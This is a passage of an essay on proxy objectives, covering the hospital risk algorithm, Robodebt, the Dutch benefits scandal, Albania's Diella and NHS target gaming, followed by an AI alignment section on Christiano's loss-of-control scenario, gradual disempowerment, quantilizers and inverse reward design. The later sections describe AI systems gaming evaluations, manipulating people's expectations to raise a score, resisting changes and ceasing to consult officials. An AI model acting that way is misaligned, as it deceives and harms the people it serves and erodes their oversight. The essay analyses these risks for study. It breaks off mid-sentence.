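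Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure shows the size of the gap, but a working algorithm couldn't match it, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict. The researchers also trained three new algorithms, which differed only in what they predicted:

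| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting a different quantity nearly doubled the Black share. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

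### Robodebt

In Australia, people on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records came from employers and showed how much each person had earned in a year, but not when.

For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records, and its staff had reviewed files with large differences. The department automated most of this work under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* describes how the department required people to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't, it could spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

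Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while studying and receives a benefit of $500 each fortnight. She then works for the other 13 fortnights of the year, earning $1,300 in each, and claims nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, she has received the correct amount. But her annual income of $16,900 averages $650 a fortnight. Someone who earned that while on the benefit would get only $250, so the average makes it look as though she was overpaid by $250 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she gets a bill for $3,250 that she doesn't owe.

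Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explains on the website Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are a poor assumption for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he warned about the mistake in 2017 but thought officials couldn't possibly have made it.

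The government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that it couldn't lawfully raise a debt this way. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). By then, debt collectors had pursued some people for money they didn't owe, and others had lost tax refunds.

The Albanese Government's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method came to be used. In her preface, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

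### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs. Its benefits office, part of the tax authority, used a model trained on past applications to identify features associated with mistakes. The model gave each new application a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores.

In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. It found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority. Such a risk score is also a poor measure of fraud, because a parent who misunderstands a form can enter the same wrong information as one who is cheating.

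A check could have severe consequences even when a family was only slightly short. Suppose a family received €12,000 in benefit and had to pay €3,000 of its childcare costs itself, but could prove paying only €2,900. For years, the benefits office could demand the whole €12,000 back, and the highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters on weak grounds and then refused them ordinary repayment plans.

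Parents and their lawyers fought these decisions for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the benefits office's treatment of one group of parents in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament uncovered more. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, and the government has since been compensating families.

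### Faults of the proxy and faults of government

One way to separate these faults is to imagine that each system had a perfect measure of what it was meant to find. In the US case, most of the problem would disappear, as it largely did when the manufacturer changed what its algorithm predicted. The programmes would still be too small for everyone who needed them, but they would reach sicker patients.

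Robodebt would not have produced false debts for people like the student if it had used accurate fortnightly earnings. But the proxy doesn't explain why the government adopted the scheme without a sound legal basis, or why the scheme continued for so long after people had warned about it. The same comparison of records had also done much less damage when officials treated a mismatch as a reason to look at the file. Under Robodebt, the department could treat a mismatch as evidence of a debt, and recipients had to prove otherwise.

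Much of the harm to Dutch families came from the law, the courts and the hunt for fraud, which a perfect risk score would not have changed. A perfect score would have spared parents unnecessary checks and removed the discrimination based on nationality, but a family that had failed to prove a payment of €100 would still have lost €12,000. Some parents also came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, regardless of their own scores.

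These systems were simple compared with today's AI models. Robodebt's central calculation was division. The other two used statistical models to make one narrow prediction each, and neither could read a letter from a parent or suggest a new policy. A language model could have read the student's explanation and might have noticed that she had stopped claiming when she started work. But if officials had told it to treat average income as proof, it could still have written her a clear, polite letter demanding $3,250.

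The systems' simplicity also made their faults easier to find. Anyone with a payslip could check Robodebt's arithmetic, and Obermeyer and colleagues had the hospital algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which companies rarely let outsiders see. It would be harder to find a similar mistake in a system that weighed thousands of considerations and gave a plausible reason for each decision.

### The case against predictive optimisation

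In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that the problem goes well beyond a few badly chosen proxies. They criticise using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then basing decisions about them on those predictions. The hospital algorithm is a clear example, but Robodebt isn't one because it used no machine learning and estimated past income rather than predicting outcomes.

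"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight consequential systems and argues that the same objections apply to all of them. One is the mismatch between what a system predicts and what its users care about. The paper also argues that many social outcomes are hard to predict, and that a model's training data often comes from people or circumstances unlike those it is applied to. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score.

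Accurate predictions may also fail to produce good decisions. The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but its algorithm predicted whose care would be expensive. Even a perfect measure of illness wouldn't identify the patients who would benefit most, because some very sick patients may gain little from another appointment, while a less sick patient might avoid an emergency. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

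Wang and colleagues also argue that giving people a real chance to contest decisions would use up much of the time and money that automation is supposed to save. Robodebt looked cheap partly because it shifted work from officials to recipients. The department would have saved far less if it had obtained evidence of each person's fortnightly earnings.

They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a more procedural approach. It turns ideas from the social sciences about whether a test measures what it is supposed to into questions a team can discuss before deciding whether to build a predictive tool.

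### Comparing algorithms with officials

Human officials also use crude proxies. A caseworker may judge honesty by how nervous someone looks, and a doctor may judge need by how insistently a patient asks. If a city rejects an algorithm because it is imperfect, people will make the decisions instead. Their decisions may be worse, and their reasons are harder to inspect.

The hospital study offers a direct comparison, because doctors had a say in who joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

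| How patients are chosen | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, with doctors involved | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar risk scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar risk scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

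By this measure, the doctors barely improved on chance. The patients they enrolled were no sicker than patients picked at random from those with similar scores, and the small difference in the share who were Black could easily be due to luck. Even selecting patients with an algorithm that predicted cost captured more illness than the doctors' choices did, and selecting them with one that predicted illness captured more than twice as much.

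The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and other practical matters that the simulations left out. A doctor may also have passed over a very sick patient who already had good support at home for that reason, which would count as a mistake in the table. The number of chronic conditions is a better proxy for need than cost is, but it is still imperfect.

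Studies in other fields also tend to favour statistical methods. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review of 56 years of research, which found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate on average than mental health professionals at making predictions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and others estimated that an algorithm making bail decisions in New York City could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people. They couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

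These studies score people and algorithms on how well they predict a recorded outcome, which is what the algorithms were built to do. A judge may knowingly release a mother who is likely to miss her hearing, because jailing her would put her children into care. That decision would count as an error in these studies even if most people agreed with the judge.

The evidence still undermines the presumption that human judgement is generally safer, and it strongly supports using an algorithm where people agree on what it should predict and can check its predictions. A widely used algorithm can repeat one mistake across the country, affecting far more people than one doctor's blind spot would. But the manufacturer removed most of its algorithm's measured bias by changing what it predicted, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of doctors.

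### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised to let an AI system decide much more than any of these did. Diella, a chatbot that helped people use the government website e-Albania, would become a minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption". The government gave no details of how people would supervise it. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* later reported that Diella wouldn't handle procurement alone.

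A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) cites a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation in which the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was "still in development". Staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports Rama as saying that the specifications run to 450 pages and that the World Bank has approved them, so building can begin. In March 2026, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026), he had set a 2027 target for completing the reform.

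Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to join Diella. The plans described that day were more modest than his original promise. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a file on each business so that bidders don't have to gather the same papers again. JavaNews' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that Rama also told an audience in Paris that month that he hoped a procurement process run entirely by AI would succeed.

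There is no good public evidence that Diella has awarded any tenders. It helps people use e-Albania, and 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the government credits it with more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents there. Rama promised that Diella would at least decide cases, the second of the four levels of delegation, but for procurement the government is still planning something closer to the first level, advising.

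The agency that built Diella is under investigation. ABC Color reports that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accuse officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group, allegedly in return for bribes, and have charged the agency's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, notes that no court has convicted anyone and that Diella's development isn't among the suspect tenders. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, the journalist Katerina Sula (2026) alleges that Diella is a smokescreen for corruption, but ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the platform itself for wrongdoing.

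Even a working system would need some way to recognise an honest tender. Rama has cited a rise in the number of winning companies relative to the number of tenders as a sign that more firms have access to public contracts. He may well be right, but the figure would also rise if one owner started bidding through ten companies.

Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama now says anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. A losing bidder who finds a mistake will also need someone with a duty to correct it. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions.

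## How people and institutions change under a governing measure

If an AI system did start awarding Albania's public contracts, firms would study the winning bids and change their own to match. Some would become better builders, while others would only learn to look like good ones. Either way, the system would be assessing firms that no longer behaved like the ones it was trained on.

People and institutions can change under any measure that decides who gets money, jobs or treatment. The theorems about proxies mostly describe a system adjusting features of the world, such as waits and listening time, and leave out people who know the rules and have their own plans. Those people may game the measure or come to care about it for its own sake. The system may also change what they want, so that they become easier to satisfy.

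### Waiting-time targets in England

England tried something close to the city's waiting-time objective in the early 2000s. From 2001 the health department published a star rating for each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS), based on its results on about 50 kinds of targets. A few key targets counted most, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared the NHS's reported gains with the evidence of manipulation.

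| Target | Reported gain | Evidence of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spend no more than 4 hours in an emergency department | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April–June 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but by 2003 the worst managed nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" some times to under 8 minutes |
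| Nobody waits over 12 months for a planned admission | By March 2003 almost nobody in England did, against 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | A spot check of 41 hospital trusts found deliberate misreporting at three |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and their waits didn't generally improve, so the English gains probably weren't part of a wider trend. In patient surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department also rose, from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. But the hospitals' official figure for 2004–05 was 96%, 19 percentage points higher than the patients' figure.

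The ambulance records suggest how some of these gaps arose. A graph of response times should slope down fairly smoothly past eight minutes, but in some services it had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes.

Some organisations met a target without falsifying anything and still harmed patients. One hospital shortened the wait for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients, and probably more, lost their sight over two years. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that a target for seeing a family doctor within 48 hours had made it impossible in many places to book further ahead, which apparently surprised him.

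In the studies Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. They suspect the share was growing, because managers who reported honestly could see that they were worse off for it. They conclude that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, since nobody had systematically audited the data. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes Nicholas Timmins's later verdict that there is "no doubt" the approach worked and that waits fell "sharply and steadily". Both conclusions can be right, since waits fell but the star ratings were unrelated to the quality of adult critical care, and nobody could tell from the waiting figures what had happened to the eye patients.

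### When people know how the system scores them

Patients can respond to a rule, just as managers can. Suppose the city has 1,000 older residents, of whom 200 need home nursing. People who need it tend to see a doctor more often, so the system offers nursing to anyone who saw a doctor at least six times in the past year. At first 240 residents qualify, and 160 of them need nursing.

Then residents find out about the rule. Say a nursing place is worth 10 points to each of them, and an extra visit to the doctor costs 3 points in time and trouble. Anyone up to three visits short will now make them up. If 230 residents are in this position, and only 30 of them need nursing, the city gets the second row below:

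| Rule | Residents who qualify | Those who need nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Six visits, before residents know | 240 | 160 (67%) |
| Six visits, once they know | 470 | 190 (40%) |
| Nine visits, once they know | 240 | 160 (67%) |

The city can recover its old accuracy by asking for nine visits, because only people who would have made six anyway will bother to reach nine. But doctors then spend time on visits that nobody needs. The stricter rule also hurts people who find it hard to get to a clinic. If 40 of the 160 are nearly housebound and they lose 6 points for each visit, they will make at most one extra visit, so those with six or seven will give up. If all 40 are in that position, the share of nursing places going to people who need them falls to 60%, and the people who lose out are the ones a nurse should probably have visited first.

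Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. Retraining the model on new data doesn't solve it. The model would give less weight to six visits and more to some other sign of need, which would work only until residents learned about that sign too.

Some responses to a measure do good. If the city gave priority to people who had attended a class on preventing falls, residents who attended only to get a nurse might still fall less. Manheim describes a worse case, where a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for asking them. Students will then probably ask questions that waste everyone's time.

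AI developers respond to measures too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares them with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during the test. An AI model can learn to do well under test conditions without its developer intending it, and there is evidence that leading models can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them. A city that tests a budget system before giving it more power may therefore learn mainly how it behaves in tests.

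### Taking the measure as one's own aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what happens when someone with rich, subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions by that version instead. People in this position no longer see a difference between the measure and what they care about, whereas a manager who falsifies a waiting time still knows that the patient waited. For example, a woman might buy a step counter because she wants to be healthy, and a year later be pacing her kitchen late at night on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps.

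Manheim describes a related mistake called *surrogation*, in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal. Reminding them what the measure was for can correct this, but a reminder may not help after value capture, because the person now cares more about the number than about its purpose.

In the city, a nurse who once hated seven-minute appointments might come to take pride in seeing 51 patients a day. The council would then lose one of the people most likely to tell it what the waiting-time figure leaves out. If it asked staff about their values, her answers would support the waiting-time objective because working under it had changed what she valued.

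But people also change their values for good reasons, and a number can prompt them to do so. A nurse who had never thought much about the waiting room might see the figures and start to care, rightly, about the people sitting in it. Nguyen complains that institutions simplify values so that the same version works for everybody, and that people then adopt this version without adapting it to their own lives. It is hard to tell whether this has happened to a particular nurse, since she will judge the change by the values she has now. Nguyen relies mostly on examples and philosophical argument, so we can't judge from them how common value capture is.

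### Systems that change what people want

Suppose the council gives up on waiting times and scores its system by how satisfied residents are. Satisfaction depends partly on what people expect, so let it equal the quality of the service minus the quality residents expect. Quality is 6 and they expect 8, which makes satisfaction −2. With the same money, the system could do either of two things:

- It could hire nurses and raise quality to 7, which would bring satisfaction to −1.
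- It could send residents well-written messages about how long people wait elsewhere, which would lower their expectations to 5 and bring satisfaction to 1.

The messages raise the system's score. Residents would answer the next survey truthfully, because they really would be more satisfied with the same service. The system could arrive at this policy without being designed to manipulate them, if it tries different wordings in its letters and keeps those that precede better ratings.

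The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms already push people toward extreme views, because people with such views are more predictable and so easier to please. Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, disputed this, saying Facebook had changed its system some time before. The Facebook and Instagram experiment that found no significant effect on feelings about the other party also counts somewhat against Russell's view.

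There is better evidence that AI systems can persuade people when that is their task. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results don't show that a budget system would try to persuade people, or that it could lower their expectations for years, but they make it hard to argue that such a system would lack the ability to persuade.

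The council could remove the system's incentive to change residents' minds by scoring it on what they wanted before it started. But residents of the district that has never had home nursing may want it only after they have tried it, and a system tied to their old preferences would ignore this. The council would have to decide which changes of mind to count, and residents' satisfaction scores can't show which ones should count.

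### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that effects like these could add up until people lost control of where their society was going. The first part of his essay, "You get what you measure", can be broken into four premises:

1. *AI speeds up progress towards easily measured goals more than towards others.* A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because a campaign can't learn to do this by trial and error.
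2. *People correct proxies when they fail, and for a while this works.* If a police force reduces complaints by making it harder to complain, reformers can notice and add a rule against it.
3. *The correcting eventually becomes too complicated for people.* They then hand it over to AI systems as well, which learn by trial and error and need an easily measured objective of their own.
4. *By then society can no longer change course.* People are getting richer, experts honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind.

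Christiano's argument doesn't require a malicious system or a sudden disaster, and he thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The second part of his essay covers a separate worry about systems that seek influence for themselves. He told commenters that he was describing one way of failing, and that his median expectation was for people to solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe.

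### The record of earlier tools

A pseudonymous critic, grue_slinky, asks in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* why AI should be different from earlier tools that could pursue only what people could put into numbers. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented a method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar, and after he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and went on a common-sense diet.

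This critic thinks people usually try a new tool on everything, see where it fails and stop using it there. People didn't give up love or justice just because computers couldn't calculate them. At the end of the 2010s, the critic also saw no particular sign that Christiano's scenario had begun.

One reply is that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, and he could see at once that its advice to drink vinegar was absurd. A system that moves money between clinics acts before anyone has read its plan, and its mistakes may look like good management. Another reply is that there is no real precedent for Christiano's scenario, in which AI runs most of the economy. Both replies weaken the comparison with earlier tools, but they make the scenario harder to test in advance. A third reply, from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, is that institutions haven't coped well at all, and that the first part of Christiano's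 essay reads like a description of current events.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, criticised the scenario on different grounds. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when people act on others' behalf, as managers do for shareholders, and Hanson thinks Christiano's fears don't fit their findings. As Stuart Armstrong relates in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom. He doubts that the child does worse, on average, when those people are more capable.

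History offers some support for the opposite view. In 1483, Richard III took the throne of England from his twelve-year-old nephew, Edward V, whose protector he was. Economists' models usually assume that courts and contracts will restrain an agent, but Richard could ignore them. Christiano's own answer was that AI will probably still make people richer in absolute terms, but he fears that their share of influence over the future will shrink. That could happen even while every shareholder was getting a good return.

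### Whether society could still change course

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, thinks the original essay left the last premise unclear, and describes five things that could stop people from correcting the systems. They can all be imagined in the city:

- *Competition.* Neighbouring cities report shorter waits, so a council that turns its system off looks incompetent at the next election.
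- *Lobbying.* The company that sells the system opposes new rules. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
- *Ambiguity.* Most of the figures are improving, and it isn't clear that anything is wrong.
- *Dependence.* Nobody is left in the finance office who can draw up a budget by hand.
- *Opposition.* The system itself works against attempts to change it, because a change would lower its score.

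Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns to keep up with the others, and trade with the British made people better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The comparison shows how a series of sensible decisions can leave a people with much less control over their future. But the British had aims of their own from the start, and Christiano doesn't assume this about AI systems in the first part of his argument.

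Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, broadly agreed with Clarke but thought that dependence and opposition mattered more than the other three. Clarke had also claimed that tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch than tampering by people. Shah questioned this because researchers can inspect a model far more easily than a brain. Another commenter replied that you can at least ask a newspaper editor why she put a story on the front page. A council using such a system would need to know whether the system's stated reason for cutting a clinic was the real one.

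*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, markets and culture serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep them reasonably content, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems do most of the work, these pressures weaken even if no system seeks power. If people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers may have more money and freedom to influence the state.

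One reply is that people would still have votes and could still own the companies. Oil-rich states give some idea of how much this would help. Many governments that can live on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has kept them. This suggests that institutions can outlast a government's need for its people's labour. But Norway still needs Norwegians for nearly everything else, so its example doesn't show what would happen if it didn't need them.

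Others doubt that people would drift into this if they had good AI systems to warn them. Carl Shulman made a similar point in a 2019 comment on Christiano's essay. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it straight away to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as manipulation for clicks. So he expected society either to recover or to lose nearly all control, rather than stay in between for long. Recovery depends on the first systems being good enough to help with the hard-to-measure work of improving their successors. If they aren't, people may be unable to tell whether the systems' help is any good.

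### Evidence and forecasts

Christiano's second premise has plenty of support. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm changed what the algorithm predicted, and Robodebt ended, though it took four years. Both corrections came from people outside the system who could check it, and both are evidence about simple systems. The third and fourth premises are forecasts, as is the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The five obstacles to changing course have all hindered reform before, but nobody has shown that they would make it impossible. The forecasts are also hard to test, because in the early stages we would expect rising prosperity and improving figures whether things were going well or badly.

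The evidence on the first premise is mixed. Developers can let a model practise programming millions of times and automatically check whether its code runs, but they have no similar check for advice about how to live. Tobias Baumann objected in a comment that this was a limitation of machine learning at the time, and that a generally intelligent system could pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI needn't have this limitation, though he thought overcoming it would in some sense mean solving alignment.

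AI may also make some goods easier to measure. If patients agreed to let the clinics record their appointments, a language model could estimate how often nurses interrupt them and whether they get to say why they came. The city could then measure listening for the first time, probably at a cost it could afford. Once budgets depended on this figure, nurses might learn to pause in the right places without paying attention. The city could catch some of this by asking a sample of patients soon after their appointments whether anyone had listened to them, which patients are good at judging. It has no such check on whether a change to the schools will make today's children wiser at forty, so the first premise still looks plausible for goods like that.

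## Ways to limit the harm from an imperfect objective

A city that can't measure whether its schools make children wiser can still decide how much to rely on the figures it has. It could build an AI system that treats its stated goal as uncertain and asks for guidance. It could also make the system pursue the goal less aggressively, or leave some decisions to people. Each option gives up some of what the city wanted from the system, and each can fail.

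### Treating the goal as evidence

In 2016 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which models a person and a machine as partners in a game. Both score points according to the person's values, which only she knows. Both therefore do better if she teaches the machine and it watches her, asks questions and accepts corrections.

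A year later, Hadfield-Menell and others applied a similar idea to goals that designers write down. In *inverse reward design*, the system assumes that its designers chose an objective because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. It treats the objective as much weaker evidence about other situations. Suppose the council wrote "shorten waits" when every appointment lasted ten minutes. Because the objective doesn't mention appointment length, an ordinary system would infer that the council doesn't care about it, while a system using inverse reward design would remain uncertain.

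Suppose cutting appointments to seven minutes is worth 10 points if the council cares only about waits, but −20 if it also cares about listening. The system can ask the council first, which subtracts 1 point for the delay and officials' time, and then make the cut only if the council says listening doesn't matter.

| Probability that listening matters | Cut without asking | Change nothing | Ask first |
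|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The system does best by asking whenever the probability is between 5% and 90%. It will ask without being ordered to, because the expected result is better by its own objective. It has a similar reason to let an official switch it off, since she probably has information it lacks.

Marklund and colleagues think this kind of learning might reduce risk without making systems less capable. Designers could give feedback as they watch the system act, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. Their proof that a safe objective needs a huge amount of information applies only to objectives fixed in advance, and they don't establish whether continual updating would avoid catastrophe.

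The last row of the table shows how the method can fail. If the system assigns zero probability to the possibility that listening matters, Bayes' rule prevents any evidence from raising it. Suppose its designers allowed for only two possibilities: the council cares about waits alone, or about waits and readmissions. When officials object to seven-minute appointments, the system infers that they are worried about readmissions. It then finds a way to shorten appointments without raising readmissions, and the officials object again. Neither possibility explains the second objection, so the system attributes it to human error. Eventually it assigns such a high probability to the wrong answer that it stops consulting the officials.

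Designers could widen the set, perhaps by having a language model suggest other things the council might care about. They could also include the possibility that the set is missing something important. But the system would then need a rule for what to do in that case, and the obvious one, leaving things as they are, would rule out most improvements.

Neth doubts that learning people's preferences is any easier than constructing a good proxy, because under standard assumptions, knowing a person's preferences means knowing her utility function. A system that learns preferences by asking people would still need assumptions about how their answers relate to their values, and it would need people with time to answer. If it adjusted 40 services every week and asked officials about each change, they would face over 2,000 questions a year and might well start approving its proposals without reading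 them.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

Another approach is to accept that the objective is wrong somewhere and stop the system from searching for the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed such a design, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

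A quantilizer starts with the range of things people would ordinarily do. In the city, these might be the plans that budget staff would write, each with the probability that they would write it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by its objective, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its ordinary probability. If *P* is the ordinary probability of a plan *a* and *Q* is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then:

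$$Q(a) \le \frac{P(a)}{q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm of ordinary plans}$$

With *q* = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before, so expected harm can't rise more than tenfold. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this limit covers even kinds of harm that nobody has measured or thought of.

In the earlier case of 10,000 plans, the judge is right about all but ten, which are terrible but get the highest scores. Suppose the quality of the other plans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, and each terrible plan is worth −100.

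| Plans the system picks from | Chance of a terrible plan | Average quality of the others | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 0 | −0.1 |
| Best-scoring half | 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Best-scoring tenth | 1% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Best-scoring hundredth | 10% | 2.7 | −7.6 |
| Only the top-scoring plan | 100% | – | −100 |

With these numbers, the best-scoring tenth is about right. If a terrible plan were worth −1,000, the city would do better to let its staff choose in the usual way than to use any of these settings. To pick a good value of *q*, the city would need to know roughly how often ordinary plans go badly wrong and how bad the results would be.

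The limit on harm also limits benefit. If one ordinary plan in a billion contains a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will find it at most ten times in a billion, so it will rarely discover anything new.

Quantilization also depends on ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. If staff routinely write plans that neglect patients, the quantilizer will choose among those plans and may favour the worst. For a service that doesn't exist yet, it isn't clear which plans would count as ordinary.

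Small risks can also add up when the system makes many choices. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that staff would take half a minute off appointments. The chance that they would do this six years running, cutting appointments from ten minutes to seven, is one in a million. But if the cut scores best every year, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will make it every year. The city could instead have the system choose a complete six-year plan, which would limit the chance of this sequence to ten in a million but make it harder to respond to events.

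Cross and colleagues think developers shouldn't rely only on training and testing a system before release, so they would like to see designs such as quantilizers.

### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Marklund and colleagues describe two ways developers already limit optimisation: stopping training early and penalising a system for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Developers often use this penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

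The usual penalty protects much less well than a quantilizer's limit when a proxy contains a huge error. Under the penalty, each plan's probability follows the same formula as in the railway example. Suppose one plan in 10,000 scores 100 by mistake and the rest score 0. Even when the optimisation pressure *k* is only 0.1, the system picks the mistaken plan about 69% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would pick it at most 0.1% of the time.

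*Correlated Proxies* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, suggests a stricter penalty. It starts from a proxy that is correlated with true utility under some reference behaviour, such as what staff do now, and examines how far a system can depart from that behaviour before the correlation stops being useful. The penalty is based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows very quickly when the system makes something much more common than it was. It counts the situations the system brings about over time as well as its individual choices, so six small cuts in a row could count as a large departure.

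A simple calculation shows what this can guarantee. If the proxy and true utility have a correlation of *r* among ordinary plans, then:

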